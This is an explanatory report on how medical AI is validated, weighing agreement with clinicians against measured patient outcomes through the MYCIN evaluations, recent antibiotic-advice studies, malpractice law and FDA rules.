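# Validating medical AI: agreement with clinicians or benefit to patients

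## What it means to check a medical AI against clinicians

A clinical AI system uses information about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and past prescriptions, to produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment plan. Hospitals and regulators want evidence that the system works before patients depend on it. One common kind of evidence is a comparison with clinicians. Researchers give the AI a set of cases, find out what clinicians decided in the same cases, and calculate the percentage in which the two match. This percentage is easy to understand and fairly easy to obtain, since researchers don't have to wait to see how the patients fare.

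Checking a medical AI against clinicians is cheap because it doesn't track whether patients get better, but this is also its weakness. Agreement with a clinician's decision is at best a sign that patients will improve. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how good a sign it is and whether any better test is practical.

Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of AI that helps choose antibiotics for adults in hospital. Their review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, includes ten studies. Three of the ten tested a system that clinicians were using on real patients. The other seven did not use the AI in patient care, and mostly compared its recommendations with physicians' decisions or old records.

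### One patient, three scores

In an invented example, a woman of 45 comes to a clinic after two days of burning when she urinates, but no fever. The clinician suspects a bladder infection and sends a urine sample to the laboratory. The laboratory needs one to three days to grow the bacteria and test which drugs stop them, so she needs an antibiotic before the results arrive. The clinician records trimethoprim as the treatment choice, while an AI system with the same notes proposes nitrofurantoin. Both are ordinary first choices for a bladder infection. The clinic is running a trial, which randomly assigns her the AI's choice.

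The AI's choice is wrong if it is judged by her clinician's prescription. Five specialists then read the notes without knowing who chose which drug. They notice that she took trimethoprim two months ago, which makes resistance to it more likely, and four of the five prefer nitrofurantoin, so the AI's choice is right by the panel's judgment. But it fails when judged by her recovery, because a week later she still has symptoms, the laboratory has grown a bacterium resistant to nitrofurantoin, and the clinician switches the drug.

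With small changes to the story the scores come apart in other ways:

| Version of the case | Against her clinician | Against the panel | Against her recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes nitrofurantoin, clinician trimethoprim; she takes nitrofurantoin and stays ill | Miss | Match | Failure |
| AI and clinician both choose trimethoprim; the panel objects; she recovers anyway | Match | Miss | Success |
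| AI and clinician both choose trimethoprim; the panel approves; she stays ill | Match | Match | Failure |

Patients recover fairly often on a poorly chosen drug, as in the middle row. Patjas, Jokiranta and Kantele (2024), in *Urinary tract infections*, followed Finnish adults and compared each patient's first antibiotic with the laboratory's test of the bacteria. When the bacteria were susceptible to the drug, 161 of 186 patients (about 87 percent) got better on it. When the bacteria were resistant, 23 of 58 (about 40 percent) still did. One woman's recovery is therefore weak evidence that her antibiotic was a good choice, and outcomes from a few hundred patients are much stronger evidence.

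The invented clinic had to be running a trial because the patient would normally have taken the clinician's trimethoprim. Her outcome would then have been a result of trimethoprim and could not have been used to judge the AI's proposal. Randolph Miller's editorial *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (2002) points out that each patient follows a single course, and what a different treatment would have done remains a hypothesis.

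A real study from Lima, *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the invented case. The researchers asked 194 physicians to choose antibiotics for 42 real urinary infections and compared their 224 answers with those of an AI product called OneChoice. These physicians had an easier task than the invented clinician because they could see the laboratory results. Their first choice matched the AI's in only 50.9 percent of the evaluations, but a panel of outside experts, who did not know which answers were the AI's, preferred the AI's answer in 102 of the 110 mismatches.

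The study did not measure whether any patient did better. The panel also did not review the cases where physician and AI agreed, so a mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed. Some of the study's authors work for the company that makes OneChoice.

### What each score measures

The first score, averaged over many patients, gives an *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the AI's decision matches the clinician's. Studies also call it concordance, consistency or alignment rate. The last name can mislead, because in writing about AI safety "alignment" usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. In a clinical study, an alignment rate measures only how often the AI and the clinician made the same choice, as in the 99.2 percent reported for Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot.

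An agreement rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. In the Lima study the drug, the dose, the interval and the length of treatment all had to be the same. In an earlier survey on bloodstream infections, as Gómez de la Torre and colleagues recount, OneChoice agreed with physicians 96.1 percent of the time if any of its suggestions counted and 74.6 percent if only its top suggestion did. It matters, too, which clinicians do the choosing. On the urinary cases, infectious disease specialists matched the AI's first choice 65.7 percent of the time and other physicians 44.2 percent. (Many studies add Cohen's kappa, a figure that corrects agreement for chance.)

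A study's *reference standard* is whatever researchers treat as correct when they score the AI. Machine-learning papers call it ground truth. For the invented patient, it could be her own clinician's decision, a panel's judgment, or what happened to her afterwards. Medical usage is stricter. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, reserves the term for the best available way of telling whether a patient has the condition in question. On this view, researchers who compare an AI with something weaker should avoid words like "accuracy" and claim only agreement. By that rule, a study that scores an AI against one busy clinician's prescription measures only agreement.

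Her recovery is a *patient outcome*, which is something that happens to the patient, such as recovery, symptoms, hospital admission or death. The other two scores assess the decision, not its result. A *process measure* also leaves out the result but is broader, recording how care was given, such as whether the chart shows an appropriate antibiotic. Either kind of measure can change without the other. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, a randomized trial of computer prompts for hospital patients with urinary infections, found that the prompts reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics but did not change the length of hospital stays or the days to intensive-care transfer. This was a good result for the trial, which aimed to spare the stronger drugs without harming anyone, but it would be disappointing for a product that promised to make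 patients healthier.

A *surrogate endpoint* falls between process and outcome. It is a measurement that stands in for an outcome such as symptoms or death. If the clinic tested the woman's urine again after a week and found no bacteria, that would be a surrogate for her feeling well. Researchers use surrogates because they can be measured sooner and in fewer patients. In 2002 William Hersh and two colleagues, in an editorial printed beside Miller's, urged a large diabetes trial to measure complications and deaths, not just blood sugar and blood pressure. Steven Shea replied for the trial that this would take a much larger sample and a longer follow-up, and that many clinicians would accept better readings as a benefit. Anyone who tests a medical AI faces the same choice between a smaller, faster study and one that measures complications and deaths.

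The last term is *confounding*, a difference in results that comes from which patients got a treatment and not from the treatment itself. Suppose a researcher uses old records instead of a trial to compare patients who happened to receive the drug the AI recommends with patients who did not. If the second group was sicker to begin with, it will do worse even if the drugs work equally well. For example, some patients in the Finnish data had bacteria with an enzyme that defeats many common antibiotics. About 53 percent of them started on a drug that did not match the laboratory test, compared with 8 percent of the other patients. Their infections had also gone beyond the bladder more often, in 30 percent of cases compared with 16 percent. So part of the gap between 87 and 40 percent may come from worse infections and not from worse choices of drug.

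### Learning from clinicians and being scored on them

Researchers can use clinicians' decisions to train a medical AI, to evaluate it, or both. In training, they can adjust the model on thousands of records of patients and prescriptions until it predicts what the doctor chose. In evaluation, they can score the finished model on whether it makes the same choice as the doctor.

*Antimicrobial resistance crisis*, a review, describes a model for urinary infections that Yelin and colleagues built. The model used ten years of records, covering more than 700,000 infections, to predict from a patient's history which drugs the bacteria would resist. It learned nothing from doctors' choices. When the team tested it on a year of past cases, again with laboratory results as the reference standard, the share of treatments that did not match those results fell from over 8 percent to below 6 percent. A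 researcher could instead score the same model on how often it picks the doctor's drug, but it would then lose marks whenever it corrected the doctor. Similarly, a model trained only to copy prescriptions can be tested in a randomized trial and scored on the number of patients who recover.

Today's large language models fit neither description neatly. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) tabulated the training data of general-purpose medical models and found mostly text, such as publications, clinical guidelines and exam-style questions, along with real patients' notes and images for some models. The only models they found that learn from treatments paired with patient outcomes were small ones built purely from electronic health records. A typical medical chatbot has therefore learned more from what experts write than from what clinicians prescribe, and very little from what happened to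 patients afterwards.

Training a model to imitate clinicians limits what it is likely to learn. Evaluating it by how often it agrees with clinicians creates a separate problem, because the agreement rate doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Two models that each agree with clinicians 90 percent of the time get the same score, even if one makes better decisions than the clinicians in the remaining cases and the other makes dangerous ones.

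### MYCIN, 1979

Researchers were checking medical software against clinicians long before current AI. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN was an expert system that reasoned from knowledge its developers had drawn mostly from the experience of infectious disease specialists, and partly from published cases and hospital records.

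In their first two evaluations, MYCIN's developers asked specialists to review the program's advice on 15 cases of bloodstream infection. The approval rate was about 75 percent both times, below the 90 percent the team had hoped for. According to their account in *The Problem of Evaluation*, they could not tell whether 75 percent was poor, because nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The reviewers also knew that they were grading a computer, and some of their comments were about computers. One objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

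Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, corrected both faults. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every case from a written summary. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote down how they would have treated each case, and graded all hundred prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one was a program.

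Evaluators judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 percent of 80 ratings. The five faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, the treatment actually given scored 57.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings, so the result supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists, but little more.

Outside specialists rejected the treatment prescribed by the patients' own doctors more than 40% of the time. If the team had scored MYCIN by how often it matched those doctors, MYCIN would have lost points for departing from treatment that many experts thought wrong.

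A second test measured whether each prescription would have worked against the germ that the laboratory eventually identified. MYCIN, three of the faculty and the treating doctors did not fail in any of the ten cases. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the book version of the paper, attributes the treating doctors' result partly to their giving several broad antibiotics at once. They used two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A test of coverage alone favors this habit, even though it exposes patients to more side effects.

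*The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the team did not judge MYCIN by how the patients did. Some patients die of severe infections despite the best available care, and some improve on the wrong drug. A program could also recommend drugs that cover every likely germ, only for the patient to have a rare one that no expert would have expected. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. This argument is sound for a single patient, and the Finnish recoveries support it. It is weaker for a large group, where luck tends to even out, but the team had only ten cases.

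The experts' judgments were not a firm standard either. A later analysis of the same ratings found that two specialists picked at random disagreed four times in ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, the specialists reached no two-thirds majority either way. The 1979 paper left MYCIN's effect on patient care to later research.

Three positions have grown out of this history. Supporters of matching hold that an AI is safe enough to use if it reliably makes the same decisions as competent clinicians, because patients already rely on that standard. Supporters of outcome measurement, including Kaul and Khurshid, hold that medicine exists to make patients better, and that only data on what happened to treated patients can show whether an AI does so. In *adjudication*, experts review the cases where the AI and the clinician differ and decide whose decision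 was better. Its supporters hold that most of what can be learned from a test comes from these disagreements, and that qualified people can judge them without waiting for the patients' results.

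## The case for matching what clinicians do

Supporters of validating medical AI by its agreement with clinicians generalize from cases where an AI and a doctor would make the same decision. For example, a woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years and needs a new supply. Her doctor would renew the prescription, and so would an AI that has her record. The tablet will have the same effect on her whoever approves it, so if the doctor's decision is good enough for her, the AI's is too.

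### Inherited evidence

Set out as premises, the main argument is short:

1. Researchers have already tested most of the treatments that clinicians use.
2. An AI that picks the same treatment for the same patient inherits that evidence, because the effect of a treatment does not depend on who chose it.
3. A trial of the AI itself would therefore add little.

Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues rely on something close to the second premise in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025). They own shares in Doctronic, the company in the Utah pilot. They counted its AI's treatment plan as consistent with a clinician's if the two would lead to similar results for the patient. They did not score the AI against the right answer, because what is right is "sometimes ambiguous". They argue that a diagnosis is often uncertain and that clinicians check it by ordering tests or trying a treatment, so the plan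 matters more than the diagnosis. For example, two doctors can disagree about what caused a sore throat and both send the patient home with painkillers.

Suppose that an AI and clinicians choose the same treatment for 99 patients in every 100, and that researchers randomly assign 10,000 patients to receive either the AI's choice or the clinicians'. About 9,900 of them would get the same treatment either way, so the assignment could affect only about 100 patients, some 50 in each group. If those 100 did a little better or worse, chance variation among the other 9,900 would probably hide it. The trial would be expensive and would most likely find no detectable difference, as supporters of matching would predict.

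The argument depends most on its second premise. The first matters for the conclusion that patients benefit, but it isn't needed for the more modest conclusion that the AI does as well as clinicians, because identical choices give identical results even if the treatment is useless. But a trial of an antibiotic shows only that the drug cures bladder infections in the kind of people who joined the trial. It doesn't show that the woman in the clinic has a bladder infection, or that her kidneys can cope with the drug. Her clinician has to judge that, and the trial did not test how well clinicians do so. An AI that matches the clinician's choice of drug relies on the same judgment, including any mistake in it.

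The argument is therefore most plausible for routine, narrow and well-studied decisions. When a patient needs a prescription renewed, a doctor has already made the diagnosis, the patient has tolerated the drug, and her record contains most of what could change the decision. The argument is much less plausible for cancer treatment, where researchers once tested IBM's Watson for Oncology by its agreement with specialists. It is also weaker where doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that regulators have not approved. Kaul and Khurshid cite an estimate that such uses make up 30 to 80 percent of prescribing in some fields. Good trials support some of these uses, but the AI's evaluators can't assume that any given use has such support.

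### What the record leaves out

Clinicians also notice things that are never recorded. In one visit from the Doctronic study, a 41-year-old woman told the AI she had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI listed a viral infection first and suggested a strep test. The clinician who then saw her by video learned that her daughter had just come down with strep, and treated the mother for it straight away. A reviewer who had only the AI's notes could easily have thought the clinician acted too hastily. Hayat and colleagues compare this to the "attending effect", in which a senior doctor hears a different story from the same patient than a trainee did.

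Supporters of matching can argue that a clinician's decision already takes account of what she noticed about the patient, while the alternatives can miss it. A panel that reads the notes afterwards doesn't have everything the clinician saw. Researchers who estimate treatment effects from old records can't fully adjust for confounding, because the data may not include how ill a patient looked.

A high agreement rate can also suggest that unrecorded details, such as those about the daughter, matter little for a particular task. An AI without those details can match the clinician only by luck or because they rarely change the decision, and luck is an unlikely explanation if the two chose independently and agreed almost every time.

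An evaluator could score an AI against clinical practice guidelines, the recommendations that medical societies and public bodies publish, instead of against clinicians' decisions. But doctors often depart from guidelines, and Kaul and Khurshid cite a study suggesting that physicians follow them less closely when treating their own relatives. They suggest that doctors take a more personal approach when the patient matters to them. If so, some departures reflect good judgment, and a clinician's decision is a better target than the guideline. The study is weak evidence for this, however, because doctors may also treat their relatives less carefully or more informally.

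### How courts judge doctors

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States has to show that her treatment fell below the *standard of care*, the level the law expects of a reasonable clinician, and not only that the result was bad. According to Peters (2024), legal scholars throughout the twentieth century believed that doctors set this standard through their customary practice. Other occupations did not have this privilege. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices and can't set its own test of care.

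The older malpractice rule favors matching what clinicians do, since a doctor who followed customary practice had met the standard of care. That rule has since changed. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, part of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Restatements are summaries of the law that courts often consult but don't have to follow. Section 5 requires the care that similar providers would regard as competent in the same or similar circumstances. Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it, as UNLV Law's *Chapter 4.B.1* explains. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) points out that juries can now sometimes overrule a customary practice, but predicts that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for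 now.

Mark Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, stresses how much authority the profession keeps. In *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, Hall (2026) argues that what other professionals regard as competent still decides the matter, and that jurors may not substitute their own view. The two accounts are compatible, because doctors can share a habit that few of them would defend as competent.

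Agreement with the clinicians on duty shows that an AI does what doctors do. To find out whether doctors would regard its decisions as competent, researchers have to ask other doctors, as MYCIN's evaluators did in 1979. A plain agreement rate therefore has less support under the new standard than it had under the old one.

The restatement also gives guidelines a new role. Under Section 6(b), evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that she met the standard of care, but a patient can't win merely by showing that the doctor departed from one. Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a woman at ordinary risk of breast cancer that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last scan, the woman learns she has advanced cancer. The doctor can put her defense to a jury without an expert witness because a federal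 task force considers a scan every two years sufficient for such women. If the woman has no expert either, and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice to scan every year, her claim fails.

Hall defends the difference because more than one approach is often reasonable and guidelines often describe ideal care, not the minimum. Stewart and Peck (2025), two plaintiffs' lawyers who advised on the project, disagree. In *A BRIDGE TOO FAR*, they object that the rule lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them against doctors in the same way, and that it lets the profession write its own standards. They add that guidelines vary in quality and often conflict, and cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organizations.

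Supporters of matching can point out that malpractice law accepts ordinary competent care and doesn't demand the best possible result. But that law exists to decide who pays for an injury, not to find out which treatments work. Kaul and Khurshid warn that an AI that relies on guidelines may produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate".

### Licensing, speed and scarcity

Before practicing independently, doctors pass examinations and treat patients under supervision, in a residency that in the United States typically lasts about as long as medical school. Licensing boards don't run randomized trials to test whether a new doctor improves patients' outcomes. If an AI passes the same examinations and experienced physicians find that its decisions match theirs, it seems odd to require such a trial for the AI.

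US regulators are considering something similar. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes a "competency" approach to generative AI at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Utah's pilot also borrows from medical training by having physicians review the AI's early renewals before it works alone.

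The analogy with medical licensing has limits. Residents see what happens to the patients they treat, which Kaul and Khurshid regard as a crucial part of training that medical AI almost entirely lacks. A model's blind spot can also harm more people than a doctor's, because the model repeats the error in every clinic that uses it. Licensing is a good precedent for starting gradually under supervision, but a weaker argument for doing without outcome data once an AI treats large numbers of people.

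A more practical advantage of agreement tests is speed. Hayat and colleagues drew their 500 cases from a single week of visits, and in each case a clinician made the final treatment decision. By the time a trial had counted enough strokes among patients with high blood pressure, the company would probably have replaced the model. With an agreement test, researchers can check each new version in weeks and catch some dangerous choices before they reach any patient, so even people who want outcome trials have reason to run one first.

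Where clinicians are scarce, delay itself harms patients. Hayat and colleagues cite forecasts that the world will lack 11 million health workers by 2030, and an estimate that eight million people a year die of treatable disease. Doctronic's article *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) describes a hypothetical child who develops strep throat at ten at night, 40 miles from the nearest clinic, and whose family's alternative to the AI is a night without care. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that provider shortages and cost also led Utah to start its pilot.

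The argument for matching clinicians is strong for people who would otherwise go untreated, since an AI somewhat worse than a clinician could still help them. It does not apply to patients who use the AI instead of a doctor they could have seen. Agreement studies also tend to leave out the untreated people, because a researcher can compare the AI with a clinician only if the patient managed to reach one.

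### Equivalence and expert readers at the FDA

The FDA already accepts a form of evidence inherited from earlier devices. To clear a product through the 510(k) process, a company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale in the US. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance in tests. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency cleared at least 255 for radiology in 2025.

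The 510(k) process is only a parallel to the matching argument, because it compares a new product with an older device rather than with a clinician. The FDA also limits how much a new product can rely on earlier clearances. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance and the risk of false results among the agency's reasons. The agency said that earlier clearances of similar devices do not remove the need to review new ones.

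Clinicians can help establish the correct answers used to test medical AI. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. A company can establish whether disease was present from a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination, the output of another device or the judgment of expert readers, whom the FDA calls "clinical truthers". If the company uses expert readers, the agency asks how many there were, what qualifications they had and how the company handled their disagreements. These experts should not be the clinicians whose performance the study measures.

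In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI devices in general, the FDA bases the reference standard on evidence from current practice. It recommends that companies using clinicians' evaluations report how much those evaluations vary and whether that variation is normal for the task.

Under these rules, expert opinion can serve as the truth, but agreement with it is not always enough. For the image analyzers in the 2022 guidance, a company must show that doctors perform better with the software than without it. Most of these rules also concern finding disease, where a biopsy or a later scan can often show who was right, but no biopsy can show which of two drugs would have helped a patient more.

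The rules for generative AI are still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in June 2026 that the FDA had authorized any generative AI device. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also on the agency's priority list for the 2027 fiscal year. One proposal is to sort devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this idea in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Sorting devices this way would suit the more careful version of the matching argument, because a company could rely on agreement with clinicians for a low-risk renewal but would need stronger evidence for an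 AI that starts cancer treatment on its own.

### A claim of equality

Supporters of matching don't have to claim that the AI is better than clinicians. An AI that copied every decision would produce the clinicians' results, including their failures. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", and Doctronic adds that high agreement doesn't prove either the AI or the doctors right. They also suggest that the AI sometimes did better, but they base this on adjudication, in which a physician reviewed cases where the two diagnoses differed.

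A company that promises only ordinary competent care has less to prove, and such care would be valuable for many routine tasks. According to Kaul and Khurshid, their opponents raise practical requirements that include conformity with guidelines and clinician consensus. They reply that AI should help improve current practice and resolve its uncertainties.

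## The case for measuring what happens to patients

Medicine had a similar argument about expert practice in the 1990s. In 1992 a working group led by David Sackett and Gordon Guyatt published *Evidence-Based Medicine*, which proposed a new way to train doctors. The group thought doctors relied too much on intuition, unsystematic memories of past patients and reasoning from how the body works. It wanted them to learn to find clinical research and judge its quality. As *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine* points out, the group still valued experience, but considered it insufficient on its own and a possible source of bias. In a 1996 editorial, *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett and colleagues denied that they wanted "cookbook" medicine, since doctors would still combine research with their own expertise and the patient's wishes.

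Reformers also wanted trials to count events that matter to patients. Many trials had used surrogate endpoints instead, but improving a reading did not always make the patient healthier. Some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats even increased deaths. This reform is far from complete. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18 percent of diabetes trials had an event that matters to patients as their main measure.

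Kaul and Khurshid think that developers of medical AI often treat human opinion as the correct answer, and that evaluators mostly score diagnoses and predictions without checking whether patients benefit. They want researchers to train and test medical AI on "real treatment outcomes", meaning what happened to real patients after a known treatment. In the long run, they want AI to help write clinical guidelines, not just read and cite them.

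Kaul and Khurshid trust treatment trials, as do those who favor judging medical AI by its agreement with doctors. Supporters of agreement assume that doctors' choices already reflect the trial results. Kaul and Khurshid would rather use the results directly, because guidelines and other summaries are coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

### What experience can't teach

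A doctor who prescribes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, can find out whether her patient later has a stroke, but not whether he would have had one without the drug. Kaul and Khurshid argue that this missing comparison limits how much clinicians can learn about treatment from their own practice.

Small numbers make the problem worse. Suppose a drug cuts patients' yearly risk of stroke from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A doctor with 200 such patients would expect four strokes a year without the drug and three with it, a difference she could not tell from luck. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, warns that confounding can mislead a doctor who compares patients who take a drug with patients who refuse it.

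Weisenthal adds that clinicians generally make reasonable decisions even without this comparison, perhaps because they also know how diseases and drugs work. But without it, a doctor's confidence in an untested treatment is weak evidence that the treatment works.

Weisenthal also states the difference between copying doctors and helping patients mathematically. A *policy*, π, is a rule that turns facts about a patient, X, into a treatment, T. The best policy for the patient maximizes the expected value of U(T, X), where U measures how good the result is for her, including side effects. Imitating clinicians means choosing the policy that minimizes KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the clinicians' policy and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

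Neither the imitator's formula nor an agreement rate includes U, the patient's benefit. If the doctors in a town prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a perfect imitator would do the same, no matter how many strokes followed.

The two aims can be combined by maximizing

E[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π₀)

where E means the expected value, d is the distance from the clinicians' policy and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. With a very large λ the AI does what clinicians do, and with λ at zero only the patient's benefit counts. Weisenthal accepts that some imitation is important in medicine, because departing from standard practice can cause problems, but finds it hard to say how large λ should be.

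### Scoring an AI that might be better than doctors

An AI scored on its agreement with clinicians loses points whenever it corrects them, so its score can't show that it is better than they are. Kaul and Khurshid object that measuring agreement "halts our ambitions to understand what humans do not already know". They also reanalyze HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and show that an AI grader can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other and still be much less accurate.

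Asking more clinicians helps to some extent. A group's consensus usually has a smaller error than its average member, but it keeps any mistake that most members share. Kaul and Khurshid do accept people as the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics.

Kaul and Khurshid also doubt that experts who grade an AI draw much on experience. HealthBench Professional, a newer test, has 1,135 grading criteria set by clinicians. They removed 150 that had nothing to do with clinical facts or decisions, such as those about formatting. For about 86 percent of the rest, they found direct support in a guideline or similar document. Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55 to 60 percent of the time in practice.

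The gap fits their suspicion that graders fall back on official documents, but it could have other explanations. A doctor may know the guideline and depart from it because the patient refuses the drug or can't tolerate it. Some departures are mistakes, which a test should not reproduce.

### Two patients

Kaul and Khurshid's main example comes from a published case report. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking five drugs, including diltiazem, which slows the heart, and furosemide, which makes the body shed fluid. Her feet were swollen, she was unsteady and she did not reliably take her medicines. A new scan showed her heart was pumping more weakly than before.

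Her physician realized that diltiazem was making her feet swell. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. This was a *prescribing cascade*, in which doctors mistake a side effect for a new problem and prescribe another drug for it. The physician replaced diltiazem with losartan, lowered the dose of furosemide and switched a third drug to a once-daily version so she had fewer tablets to take. The treatment worked for both the swelling and her heart.

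Kaul and Khurshid gave the same facts to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions with citations. It treated the swelling as a symptom of heart failure, and proposed at least doubling the furosemide and adding two drugs that guidelines recommend for a weak heart. It did not connect the swelling with diltiazem. Kaul and Khurshid blame its reliance on guidelines, which mostly set out what to do next for a given diagnosis and rarely include advice to check whether an earlier prescription caused the symptom.

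OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians did better. It advised stopping or tapering diltiazem, because the drug can worsen heart failure when the heart pumps weakly, and it warned against raising furosemide aggressively. But it also missed the cascade and did not suggest reducing furosemide. Since this answer also drew on current guidance and the drug's label, official documents can lead an AI to recommend withdrawing the right drug, even if for a different reason. OpenEvidence itself is therefore partly to blame for its worse answer.

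The second patient, a 28-year-old woman, had been in hospital nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. She carried a variant of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, so her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug not approved for her condition, and the inflammation resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into a multiple-choice question and ran the automated checks that RxQA, a benchmark based on drug labels, uses to confirm answers. Given the drug's label, Google's Gemini model confirmed "ineffective" as the right answer.

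Two newer Gemini models made the same mistake. When Kaul and Khurshid added the published case report, the models chose "effective, with low certainty" instead. They still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose illness came from alcohol, so the report had not simply talked them into favoring the drug. The models could reason about the case, but the label gave them too little to work with. (Pharmacists also review RxQA's questions and might have caught the error.)

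By Kaul and Khurshid's own argument, both examples have a weakness, because each rests on one patient who got better after a change of treatment, and nobody knows how she would have fared without it. No one tried OpenEvidence's plan on the older woman. It might have helped her too, since OpenEvidence cited evidence that one of the added drugs reduces hospital admissions and deaths from heart disease. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge a fair amount of scientific uncertainty in their cases. The cases are good evidence that guidelines and labels leave out things that can matter to a patient, but they don't show how often this happens.

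### How rarely researchers look at outcomes

To describe the field more broadly, Kaul and Khurshid used a review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. Chen and colleagues found 4,609 clinical studies of language models from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. Most of the studies that didn't use real patient data used simulated cases or exam-style questions.

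Of the 4,609 studies, 789 were nominally about treatment. Kaul and Khurshid had an AI model sort these by title and abstract, then checked the results by hand. They also looked for reusable benchmarks, which are sets of standard cases with fixed answers that other researchers can use to test a new model.

| Reference standard | All 789 treatment studies | 180 reusable benchmarks focused on treatment |
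|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 303 | 98 |
| Opinion of clinicians or other experts | 399 | 58 |
| Patient outcomes in records | 47 | 16 |
| Patient outcomes in randomized trials | 4 | 0 |
| Drug labels | 4 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 32 | 8 |

Guidelines and opinion account for 702 of the 789 studies, or 89 percent. Abstracts leave out details, so some studies may be in the wrong row, but such errors would have to be very common to change the overall pattern. Even the 16 reusable benchmarks with real outcomes take them from records rather than randomized trials, so they are open to confounding.

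Outcome data are also rare for AI devices that American regulators have let onto the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 5, 2025, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those 34 trials the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or a surrogate outcome, and in three it was an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

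Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Six summaries reported a randomized trial and three reported patient outcomes. Their definition of patient outcomes was looser than this report's, since it included vital signs, which are usually surrogates. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that a quarter of 903 devices came to market with an explicit statement that nobody had done a clinical performance study.

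These counts are probably somewhat low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, which could miss trials that began after clearance, and companies may hold unpublished studies. They also did not compare AI with other medical devices, which may have equally thin evidence. 78 percent of the products are for radiology, where software mostly helps doctors read images and does not choose treatments. The counts are better evidence of how little outcome data a company needs to sell an AI device in the US than of how well language models advise on treatment.

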